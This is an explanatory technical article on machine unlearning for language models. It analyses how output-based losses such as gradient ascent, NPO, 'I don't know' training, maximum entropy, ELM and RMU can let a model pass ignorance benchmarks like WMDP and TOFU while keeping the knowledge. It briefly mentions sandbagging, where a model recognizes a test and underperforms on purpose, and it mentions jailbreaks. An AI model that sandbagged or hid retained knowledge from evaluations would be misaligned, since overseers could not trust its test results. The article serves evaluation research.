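# Unlearning by training on ignorance-like outputs, and why such models can pass ignorance tests while keeping the knowledge

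## What unlearning is meant to achieve and how ignorance is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, particular knowledge. People want this for legal and safety reasons. European data-protection law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, authors have sued AI companies over books in the training data, and safety researchers want models to lack knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up such material from the web text they are trained on. Retraining a model without that text would remove the knowledge, but this is too expensive to repeat for every request, so researchers train the finished model a little further instead.

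It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. A model stores what it has learned as billions of numerical weights, and nobody can look up a fact in them, so researchers mostly ask the model questions and infer ignorance from its answers. But many unlearning methods train the model directly to produce outputs that look like ignorance, such as a low probability for the right answer, an "I don't know", a random answer, or gibberish. Tests of ignorance are often based on the same outputs. A model can therefore pass them because of its training while the knowledge is still in its weights, even if nobody tried to cheat.

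### Probabilities, losses and the two data sets

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. To write text, the software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. "Greedy" decoding always picks the most likely token.

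Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the tokens of the text. A token given a probability of 84% has a loss of 0.17, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. Training calculates how each weight affects the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly to lower it. Shifting them in the opposite direction makes a chosen text less likely, and many unlearning methods build on this.

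An unlearning method usually works with a forget set, the data whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained language models on all of them. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Because these people are invented, the experimenters know that the models learned about them only from this data.

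For *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people as targets and supplied only their names, because in real cases a fact about someone like Stephen King may come from countless pages that no one could track down. They had the original model write texts about each person to stand in for the forget set.

### Two goals under one name

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the older meaning of "unlearning". Unlearning a forget set $F$, which is part of the training set $D$, succeeds if the changed model is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. That second model is the never-trained reference, which other papers call the retrained, retain or oracle model. Because training involves randomness, the strict version compares distributions over models rather than single models.

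The other goal is to keep a model from disclosing or using hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want providers to remove such knowledge before release, so that even a user who tricks the model past its refusals (a "jailbreak") can't obtain it. In practice, they aim for low accuracy on questions about weapons-related science and unchanged accuracy elsewhere, without comparing the model to one that was never trained on that knowledge. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is a different problem and call it capability suppression, but most of the literature still uses "unlearning" for both.

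A model can meet one goal without meeting the other. A never-trained reference still gets some answers partly right, from general knowledge or lucky phrasing, so a model that fails every question scores below the reference and misses the first goal, even though it appears to do very well on the second. Conversely, a model retrained without one batch of virology papers might match its reference perfectly and still contain the same virology, learned from other training data.

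A further distinction, which applies to both, is between suppression, which keeps knowledge from showing in a model's outputs, and removal, which takes it out of the weights. A hotel manager who wants to stop giving out a guest's room number can instruct the receptionist to tell callers that there is no such guest, or can tear out the register page that holds the only record of the number. Callers hear the same answer either way, but in the first case anyone who gets hold of the register can still find the number.

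Suppression would arguably be enough for the second goal if it held against every jailbreak and all further training. That condition is hard to meet, and question-and-answer tests do not show whether a model meets it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can come from a model that is hiding knowledge or from one that never had it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has this limitation, since an unlearned model may keep hazardous knowledge and merely refuse to give it. They therefore also trained simple classifiers to find the answers in the model's internal activations, and these did little better than chance.

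### What each ignorance test measures

**Multiple-choice accuracy.** WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of expert-written, four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the scoring software picks whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit. Random guessing gives 25%, and researchers read a score near chance as a sign that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method lowered the biosecurity accuracy of the open model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

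The test is forced-choice, so the model cannot abstain. The score depends only on how the model ranks four letters against each other, so a model might put nearly all its probability on a fifth token and still score 65%. Scrambling the ranking lowers the score to chance, whether or not the model has lost the underlying fact. The test is still standard. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a new method, measures forgetting on hazardous topics by WMDP accuracy, with lower scores counted as better.

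Some tests have the model write an answer and use a metric called ROUGE-L to measure its overlap with a reference answer. The recall version gives the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, uses it on 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items and 2,879 questions about its set of famous people, plus 6,984 adversarial prompts that try to draw out the facts through methods such as role play and reversed questions. RWKU counts lower overlap as better forgetting, but it has no comparison model that was never trained on the facts to show how low the overlap should be.

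A model that doesn't know an answer can still score above zero when the score counts matching words. One question about the Harry Potter books has the answer "There's more in the frying pan." A model that was not trained on the books and guessed "There's soup in the pan" would match four of the six words. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about authors they had invented, before it was trained on any text about them.

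*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computes two overlap scores, on BBC news articles and on the Harry Potter books. One measures verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and using ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the real one. The other measures knowledge through questions. On the news articles, the original model scored 58.4 for verbatim memory and 63.9 for knowledge, while a reference model never trained on those articles scored 20.8 and 33.1. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign low probability to the forget set, scored 0 on both. If lower scores are better, it did better than the model that had never seen the articles. It also scored 0 on the retain set, which suggests general damage to the model more than forgetting.

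MUSE has a third measure that does not reward overshooting. It checks whether an outsider could tell from the model's token probabilities that the forget set was once in the training data. A statistic based on the loss tries to separate the forget set from similar texts that the model never saw, and the quality of the separation gives a number, the AUC, for which 0.5 means no separation at all. The privacy-leak score is

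$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

and should come out near zero. Strongly negative values mean that the forget set still looks familiar to the model. Strongly positive ones mean that it looks stranger than text that the model has never met, which gives the game away just as well.

**The truth ratio.** TOFU compares how likely the model finds wrong and right answers to the same question. One of its questions concerns the genre of an invented author, Carmen Montenegro. The right answer is that her "primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", in a rewording that the model did not train on, and one of five wrong answers has "Romance" in the same place. With $\tilde a$ for the reworded right answer, $\hat a$ for a wrong one and $|a|$ for an answer's length in tokens, the ratio is

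$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If the right answer gets 0.6 and the wrong ones average 0.3, the ratio is 0.5, and the model evidently favours the right answer. An ignorant model's ratio should be around 1, with a good deal of scatter, because some wrong answers sound more plausible than others.

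To account for the scatter, Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget-set question in both the unlearned model and a reference model never trained on those questions. They then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and call its p-value "forget quality". A high value means that the test detected no difference between the two models, which does not show that they are the same. A model trained to insist on "Romance" should also be distinguishable from the reference, because its ratios would be too high. On the smallest forget set, none of the four methods they tried scored above the usual threshold of 0.05.

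Some studies measure the **refusal rate**, which is how often the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. To identify these responses, *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) uses lists of text patterns, which cover "I have no idea", "drawing a blank" and statements that the subject lies outside the training data. Such a count measures wording. Maini and colleagues had already questioned whether anyone could tell that information about a person is gone just because the model always abstains when asked about them.

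A multiple-choice test can include an "I don't know" option and record how often the model picks it. This looks more like an honest report of ignorance, but the choice may depend on the option's position in the list or the question's formatting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) therefore measures how consistently a model abstains separately from how often it abstains, and attributes some high abstention scores to position and formatting.

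*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) instead turns each candidate answer into a yes-no question. A model without the fact should vary between answering yes and no, or respond that it does not know. A confident "no" to the right answer suggests that the model was trained against that answer.

A model could keep all its knowledge but print "I don't know" whenever a forget-set topic comes up. Its refusal rate would be perfect and its overlap with the reference answers close to zero. Its WMDP accuracy might not change at all, because WMDP scoring doesn't use the text the model would generate. The model would therefore pass or fail depending on which test a researcher ran.

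### Goodhart's law and the incidental effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people try to use it for control (as quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

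Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four variants:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets players who are taller than they are good.
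- *Extremal*: optimization pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its readings stop predicting the damage.
- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link. A teacher who changes the grades has not taught anybody anything.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. In the (perhaps legendary) story from colonial India, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

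The causal variant of Goodhart's law is the relevant one for unlearning, particularly the subtype Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which somebody sets the metric directly and leaves the goal unchanged. This does not require bad faith, since they attribute causal Goodhart effects to mistaken beliefs about what causes what or to a lack of foresight.

An *incidental Goodhart effect* occurs when a test stops tracking ignorance because training or selection changed the quantity it measures, without anyone intending to game it. Gaming is deliberate when a developer tunes a model to look clean, or when a model recognizes a test and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would fall under the adversarial variant, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves for models that actively manipulate the proxy. In the incidental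 case, everyone involved may sincerely want the knowledge gone, and a search for deceptive intent in the developer or the model would find none.

The effect could arise in three ways. The training loss and the test may measure the same quantity, as when training lowers the probability of the reference answer and the test then checks it. A response style learned in training, such as answering "I don't know", may carry over to the test format. Or researchers may use the test score to choose methods, settings and stopping points, which favours whatever lowers the score, whether or not it removes the knowledge.

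*Machine Unlearning Evaluations as Interpretability Benchmarks* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, had already raised this worry. It contrasted two ideals for an unlearned model. The model could behave like a retrained one, or it could behave like a randomly initialized model on the forgotten task and like the original on everything else. The post warned that aiming for the second ideal may "Goodhart" the process by adding a circuit that recognizes the forget set and injects randomness, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It reported no experiment to support this warning. It also cautioned that a near-perfect score should arouse suspicion if the score measures how closely the outputs resemble those of a random model, because a model trained only on other tasks may still do better than random on the missing one.

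## Losses computed on the model's outputs

Any loss that depends only on outputs is the same for two models with the same token probabilities on the forget set, whatever their weights contain. In principle, a model could therefore reach a low loss without losing the knowledge. For example, it could have a circuit that detects the forget set and overrides the answers, like the one in the Alignment Forum post's warning.

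Real training may or may not arrive at something like this, but the formulas show what each loss pushes the model toward and the least drastic change that gets it close. We call that change the minimal solution, although nobody has a precise way to measure how drastic a change is here.

Nearly all the methods add a forget loss to a retain loss with a weight $\lambda$. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities on that set. It protects the model's other abilities but does not affect whether the forget-set knowledge stays in the weights.

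### Gradient ascent and GradDiff

Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ under the current model, and $p_0(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the original one. Gradient ascent minimizes the average of $\log p$ over the forget set $F$:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain the idea: training on $F$ once pushed the ordinary loss down, so pushing it back up should roughly reverse that training. But $\log p$ has no lowest value. It keeps falling as the probability goes from 1% to 0.01% and onwards, long past whatever a never-trained reference would assign. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds the ordinary loss on the retain set $R$:

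$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The easiest way to satisfy these objectives is to make one particular wording of each answer improbable. This directly changes the result of any test that measures the probability of the reference answer, including MUSE's privacy-leak score, which is based on the model's loss. Overlap scores usually fall too, because greedy decoding won't produce a sentence whose tokens have become improbable.

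Take a four-option question on which the model gives A, the right answer, a probability of 0.70, and gives B, C and D 0.10 each. Suppose that gradient ascent trains on the letter A itself. From the softmax formula, the gradient for the logit $z_v$ of option $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_A}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_A = 0.30 & \text{if } v = A \\ -p_v = -0.10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

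Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size 1 lowers A's logit by 0.30 and raises each of the others by 0.10, which brings A's probability down to about 0.61. The next step of the same size lowers A's logit by 0.39, and once A's probability has fallen to 0.01, a step lowers its logit by 0.99. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on the answers it has already suppressed. Zhang and colleagues blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance quickly drops to zero and its answers turn into gibberish.

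If the correct answer, A, has probability 0.01 and the other three options have 0.33 each, the model never picks A on a forced-choice test. An ignorant model would pick the correct answer about one time in four, and would miss 20 such questions in a row only 0.3% of the time. A forced-choice score far below chance is therefore a sign of knowledge. To avoid the correct answer this reliably, the model must still carry information about which option it is, and anyone who can see the probabilities can recover the answer by picking the least likely option.

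Gradient ascent does not always push a model below chance. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* that gradient ascent alone lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 24.7% on WMDP's biosecurity questions and from 59.8% to 24.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. A model at chance on both has lost the ability to do multiple-choice exams, so its WMDP score is weak evidence about its knowledge of biology. Adding the retain loss in the biosecurity runs raised MMLU only to 25.1%.

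Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, combined gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on a retain set. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 0.663 to 0.185, mostly because the unlearned model often did not answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 0.689, though these may have been the easier ones, since the two accuracies after unlearning imply that it answered only about 27% of the set. With RMU, the WMDP paper's own method, whose loss acts on internal activations, Zephyr's accuracy on the answered questions was 0.391. The gradient-ascent method reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 0.030, far below chance, again mostly because the model did not answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 0.594.

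In the worked example, the lost probability goes mostly to the likeliest alternatives, because each step raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The logit of an alternative at 0.20 rises ten times as much as that of one at 0.02. In free text, the likeliest alternatives to a sentence are often rewordings of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this shift toward likely alternatives the squeezing effect and looked for it in a small Llama model as it unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They sampled answers from the original model and grouped them by probability. Another language model judged the most probable group to be the closest in meaning to the answers in the forget set. Gradient ascent at first made this group even more probable, until its updates wrecked the model.

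In one failed case, when asked about the professions of a fictional author's parents, the model repeated the word "always" hundreds of times. The probability of the reference answer and the ROUGE-L overlap with it were both 0.00, the best possible unlearning score on either measure.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the standard attempt to tame gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues took it from direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers, one that people prefer and one that they reject. They treated every forget-set answer as a rejected one and dropped the preferred half of the formula. With $r = p(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, and a constant $\beta > 0$, the loss is

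$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

To compare it with gradient ascent, take the derivative with respect to $\log p$. Since $p_0$ never changes, the derivative of $r^\beta$ is $\beta r^\beta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \log p} = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\beta r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}} = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

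For gradient ascent the same derivative is 1. NPO is thus gradient ascent with an adjustable weight on each answer: the weight starts at 1, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ the values for a single answer are:

| Ratio $r$ | Change in the gradient-ascent loss | NPO loss | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13.9 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 9.8 | 0.77 |
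| $10^{-10}$ | −23.0 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| $10^{-50}$ | −115.1 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

The damping is slow. When an answer has become a hundred times less likely, the weight is still 0.77. Because $p$ is the product of the answer's token probabilities, a 20-token answer reaches a ratio of $10^{-10}$ when each token falls to only about a third of its original probability. A larger $\beta$ damps the updates sooner. With $\beta = 1$, the weight at $r = 0.01$ is 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

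*Unlearners Can Lie* mistakenly claims in an appendix that NPO inherits gradient ascent's unbounded growth, arguing that the loss approximates $-\beta^{-1}\log p$ when $p$ is far below $p_0$. For small $u$, $\log(1+u)$ is close to $u$, so the loss approaches $\frac{2}{\beta} r^\beta$, which goes to zero as $r$ does. The loss grows logarithmically only when $r$ is far above 1, where it is roughly $2 \log r$ and the model has become more likely to give the forbidden answer. Zhang and colleagues state that the loss has a lower bound for any finite $\beta$, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) and Xiao and colleagues agree.

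Even with a bounded loss, the weights can keep drifting, because no finite logits bring $r$ to exactly zero and some gradient always remains. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the simplified case of logistic regression on forget examples that barely overlap, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

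The correction also does not cast doubt on the damage that *Unlearners Can Lie* measured. Its NPO model scored 43.7% on MMLU, compared with 58.5% for the original, and concentrated its first-token probability on a few rare or irrelevant tokens. Xiao and colleagues saw MMLU fall to 30.8% after NPO on the biosecurity texts. A weight of 0.77 at $r = 0.01$ seems enough to explain such damage without any unbounded loss.

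The easiest way to lower the loss is much the same as for gradient ascent, and the test result that training directly changes is again the probability of the reference answer. However, the model more often stays fluent, so the squeezing effect lasts longer. In another of their cases, Li, Wang and colleagues asked an NPO model in which language an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes her books. The original answer said she typically writes in English, to reach a global audience. The unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, although the reply still gave the correct language.

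This was a very small model, and NPO can do better. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B unlearn 20 TOFU authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that reached a forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving general performance. The resulting model tended to answer in the usual sentence patterns but with the wrong details. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserved the patterns while NPO targeted the facts. A model could answer this way whether it had lost the facts or had learned to put something else in their place.

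Several variants change how the loss lowers the target answer's probability. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length. Weighted gradient ascent scales down each token's term separately, using a power of the token's current probability. Li, Wang and colleagues propose a loss that also lowers the probability of the likeliest alternatives to each target token, to counter the squeezing effect. A model trained with this loss scored 26% on WMDP biosecurity and 52% on MMLU, compared with 27% and 43% for GradDiff. The loss covers more wordings than plain gradient ascent, but a model could satisfy it just as well by keeping the knowledge and learning a detector that overrides all of those wordings.

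### Training on a substitute answer

Instead of pushing the right answer down, a method can train the model to say something else. Given a substitute $\tilde y$ for each forget-set question, the loss is the ordinary one:

$$L_{\text{sub}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\left[-\log p(\tilde y \mid x)\right]$$

Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss has a minimum of zero, which the model reaches when it gives a fixed substitute a probability of 1. The right answer $y$ does not appear in the formula, so its probability falls only because probabilities must sum to 1.

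**"I don't know."** The TOFU paper, by Maini, Feng and colleagues, included a version in which $\tilde y$ comes from a list of stock refusals. The easiest way for the model to reduce this loss is to learn a link from the topic to the refusal. This training directly raises the refusal rate and also lowers overlap scores.

In the earlier question, A had a probability of 0.70 and the other three options had 0.10 each. Suppose "I don't know" is a single extra token, and training raises only its logit, until its probability is 0.95. The four options then share the remaining 0.05 in the same proportions as before, so A has 0.035, and B, C and D have 0.005 each. The model passes a refusal test 95% of the time if replies are sampled from these probabilities, and every time under greedy decoding. In a forced-choice test, which compares only the four options, A is still seven times as likely as each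 of the others.

The smallest sufficient change leaves the ranking untouched, but training need not preserve A's lead exactly. The loss is about 0.05 however A to D split the remaining probability, and a gradient step lowers each option's logit in proportion to its probability, so A's would drop fastest if the logits could move independently. In this simple model, A's lead over B would narrow but not reverse, because the loss would push both down equally once they were level.

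A model that learns to link a topic with refusal may also refuse unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found that such models tend to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model trained on refusals plus an ordinary retain loss scored 0.87 on one measure of its answers about real authors when it had two invented authors to forget, but only 0.005 when it had ten. The paper's own method, IDK+AP, pairs the refusal loss with a different term to protect ordinary answers, and scored 0.90 with ten authors to forget. This makes the refusals more selective, but a model that had only learned to detect the topic would also refuse selectively.

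**Random answers.** LLMU, by Yao, Xu and Liu, combines three losses. As Doshi and Stickland describe it, one is gradient ascent, one trains the model towards a random output for each forget-set input, and one keeps its probabilities on a retain set close to the original. (They left out the random-output loss in their own tests, because it suits question-and-answer data better than plain text.)

If the random target changes from step to step, the model minimizes the average loss by matching the distribution the targets are drawn from. For targets drawn uniformly from the letters A to D, this means giving each letter a probability of 0.25, and the average loss cannot fall below $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Training with this loss directly pushes forced-choice accuracy toward chance. The model's outputs then no longer rank the correct answer above the others, at least for questions in this format.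 The simplest solution is still for the model to detect questions on the targeted topic and switch to guessing.

Random guessing can also differ from what a model never trained on the forget set would do. Zhang and colleagues set up a small artificial problem with yes-or-no labels, in which the forget set and the retain set follow opposite rules. A reference model trained only on the retain set therefore makes definite but misleading predictions about the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and the other methods all came close to those predictions at some point in training, but a model trained on coin flips in place of the forget-set labels did not.

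**Generic replacement text.** For *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich replaced true information with random but sensible-sounding information and trained on the result with the ordinary loss. Here $\tilde y$ is a plausible continuation. Where the book says that Harry walked to the castle with Ron, the new text might have him walk to the office with Simon. The easiest way for the model to reduce this loss is to overwrite the association in contexts like those of the training text. This directly affects results on tests that ask the model to continue a passage, such as MUSE's test of verbatim memory. On a forced-choice test, the model may prefer the replacement if it is among the options. Otherwise, the model's original ranking of the options may survive.

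*Unlearners Can Lie* objects that a made-up substitute misleads users more than admitting ignorance does. It also notes that the approach relies on names and other features of particular entities, so it is hard to apply to a broad field like the one WMDP covers.

### Maximum entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens have the same. The maximum-entropy loss is its negative, averaged over the forget set:

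$$L_{\text{ME}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\left[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right], \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

This method's formula contains only output probabilities, so it targets the model's outputs, although *Unlearners Can Lie* classifies it with methods that randomize the model's internal features. It directly changes scores on any test that measures the model's confidence. Overlap scores also fall if the output distribution becomes flat enough, because the generated text then becomes noise.

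At the exact minimum of the loss, all logits are equal and forced-choice accuracy drops to chance. Slightly short of the minimum, accuracy may not drop at all. For example, dividing all the logits in the running example by 12.6 gives probabilities of 0.28 for A and 0.24 for each of the others. The entropy is then 1.384, close to the maximum of 1.386 for four options, but a test that picks the highest logit still picks A every time. Shrinking the differences between the logits is the easiest way to raise the entropy, and it doesn't change the forced-choice answer because it preserves their order.

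### ELM

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, criticize earlier methods for having no clear idea of how the model should behave afterwards. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), takes its target from the original model. They run that model on a text about, say, bioweapons three times: without a preface, with a preface $c_-$ which says that an expert wrote the text, and with a preface $c_+$ which says that a novice wrote it. Tokens that are likelier under the novice preface go up, and tokens that are likelier under the expert preface go down:

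$$p^{*}(v \mid x) \propto p_0(v \mid x)\left(\frac{p_0(v \mid c_+, x)}{p_0(v \mid c_-, x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. The forget loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the new model's probabilities, which is lowest when the two agree. A retain loss keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values on unrelated text, and smaller models are trained with a third loss to keep their writing fluent.

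Suppose that the expert preface gives A 0.85 and the other options 0.05 each, and that the novice preface gives A 0.40 and the others 0.20 each. With $\eta = 1$, the formula multiplies A's original 0.70 by $0.40/0.85$ and each other option's 0.10 by $0.20/0.05$. After rescaling, A has 0.22, which is already below chance, and the others have 0.26 each. With $\eta = 2$, A falls to 0.03, and the model would avoid the right answer much as it does after gradient ascent. Both targets give A less probability than the novice preface does, because the formula doesn't stop A's probability from falling below 25%.

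In practice, the scores ended up slightly above chance. Gandikota and colleagues reduced accuracy on WMDP biosecurity from 64.4% to 29.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 82.4% to about 33% for Llama-3-70B. Zephyr's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%. They also used a separate language model to measure the perplexity of the unlearned Zephyr's text on the erased topics. It was 10.9, compared with 24.8 for RMU and 6.0 for the original model, and lower values indicate more fluent text.

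The training data are texts about the topic, so the loss directly changes the probability the model assigns to an expert's next words. Scores on tests that measure overlap with a reference answer, or the probability of that answer, should change too. Forced-choice scores should also change if the contrast between expert and novice carries over to the answer letters.

ELM's target also shows unusually clearly that a model can produce ignorance-like output while keeping all its knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues compute the target by running the original model under different prefaces and combining the results. The original model's weights are unchanged, so it still has all the expert knowledge. A new model could match the target by behaving as if the novice preface were always there, which may be the easiest solution, or by losing the knowledge that made the expert preface matter.

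### The overlap between loss and test

Applied to the same four-option question, the losses leave quite different traces in the tests:

| Loss | Probability of A | Probability of "I don't know" | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0 | A |
| Gradient ascent or NPO, down to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | Never A |
| "I don't know" | 0.035 | 0.95 | A |
| Random letters | 0.25 | 0 | At chance |
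| Maximum entropy, nearly reached | 0.28 | 0 | A |
| ELM with $\eta = 1$ | 0.22 | 0 | Never A |

Gradient ascent ranks best if the only measure is the probability of the right answer, with "I don't know" training a close second. But under forced choice, the "I don't know" model answers the question as well as it did before. If lower forced-choice accuracy counts as better, the two models that avoid A rank highest, although both still tell the answers apart. Only the random-letter model looks ignorant in all three columns, and a model that kept its knowledge but had a detector that triggers guessing would have the same row.

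Yoon and colleagues argue that current benchmarks give a built-in advantage to methods that block answers, because these methods optimize what the benchmarks measure. TOFU partly guards against this by comparing the unlearned model with one that never trained on the data to be forgotten. However, Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies use TOFU without this comparison and only check whether the model fails to reproduce the answers. Reward-based unlearning can train on a test score itself, which makes the training objective and the test the same.

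The overlap is a reason to distrust a good score, but it does not show that any given model still has the knowledge. Suppressing knowledge and removing it both satisfy all of these losses, and training could end at either or at some mixture, depending on the step size, the retain loss and when it stops. *Unlearners Can Lie* trained its maximum-entropy model for at most 550 steps, with a weight of 0.1 on the forget loss and 1.6 on the retain loss. One might guess that such light training is more likely to suppress knowledge than to remove it. That guess is weaker for gradient ascent, because updates that bring MMLU down to chance may well destroy some of the targeted knowledge too. Telling suppression from removal takes experiments on the trained model, because the loss formula is the same in either case.

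## Losses computed on the model's internal activations

A forget loss can also use the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the token's vector a result computed from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's activation at layer $\ell$ is its vector after that layer. The model turns vectors into logits only after the last layer.

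Most ignorance tests measure a model's outputs, while these losses are computed on its activations. Whether this difference keeps training separate from testing depends on what the loss trains the activations to become.

### RMU

Li and colleagues published RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) together with the WMDP questions. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ and draw a random vector $u$ of length 1, which stays the same throughout training.
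2. Run forget-set text through the model and push every token's activation at layer $\ell$ towards $c\,u$, where the constant $c$ makes the target longer than a normal activation.
3. Run retain-set text through the model and penalize any departure from the activations of a frozen copy of the original.
4. Update only the weights of layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

With $a_\ell(t)$ for a token's activation in the model under training, $a^0_\ell(t)$ for its activation in the original, and $|x|$ for the number of tokens in a text, the loss is

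$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert a_\ell(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert a_\ell(t) - a^0_\ell(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$. Two forget-set tokens with activations $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ would share the target $cu = (6, 8)$. If training reached this target exactly, the later layers would receive the same vector for every forget-set token and could not distinguish one hazardous question from another. Li and colleagues also report that unusually long activation vectors in early layers seem hard for later layers to process.

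For biology, the forget set consists of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the retain set is Wikipedia text. Neither set contains the questions. RMU lowered the biosecurity accuracy of Yi-34B, a larger open model, from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. With Zephyr, however, RMU also sharply lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that Li and colleagues wanted to keep.

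RMU leaves 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers unchanged. The project's web page, describing an earlier version of the method, claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Li and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, writing that because the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

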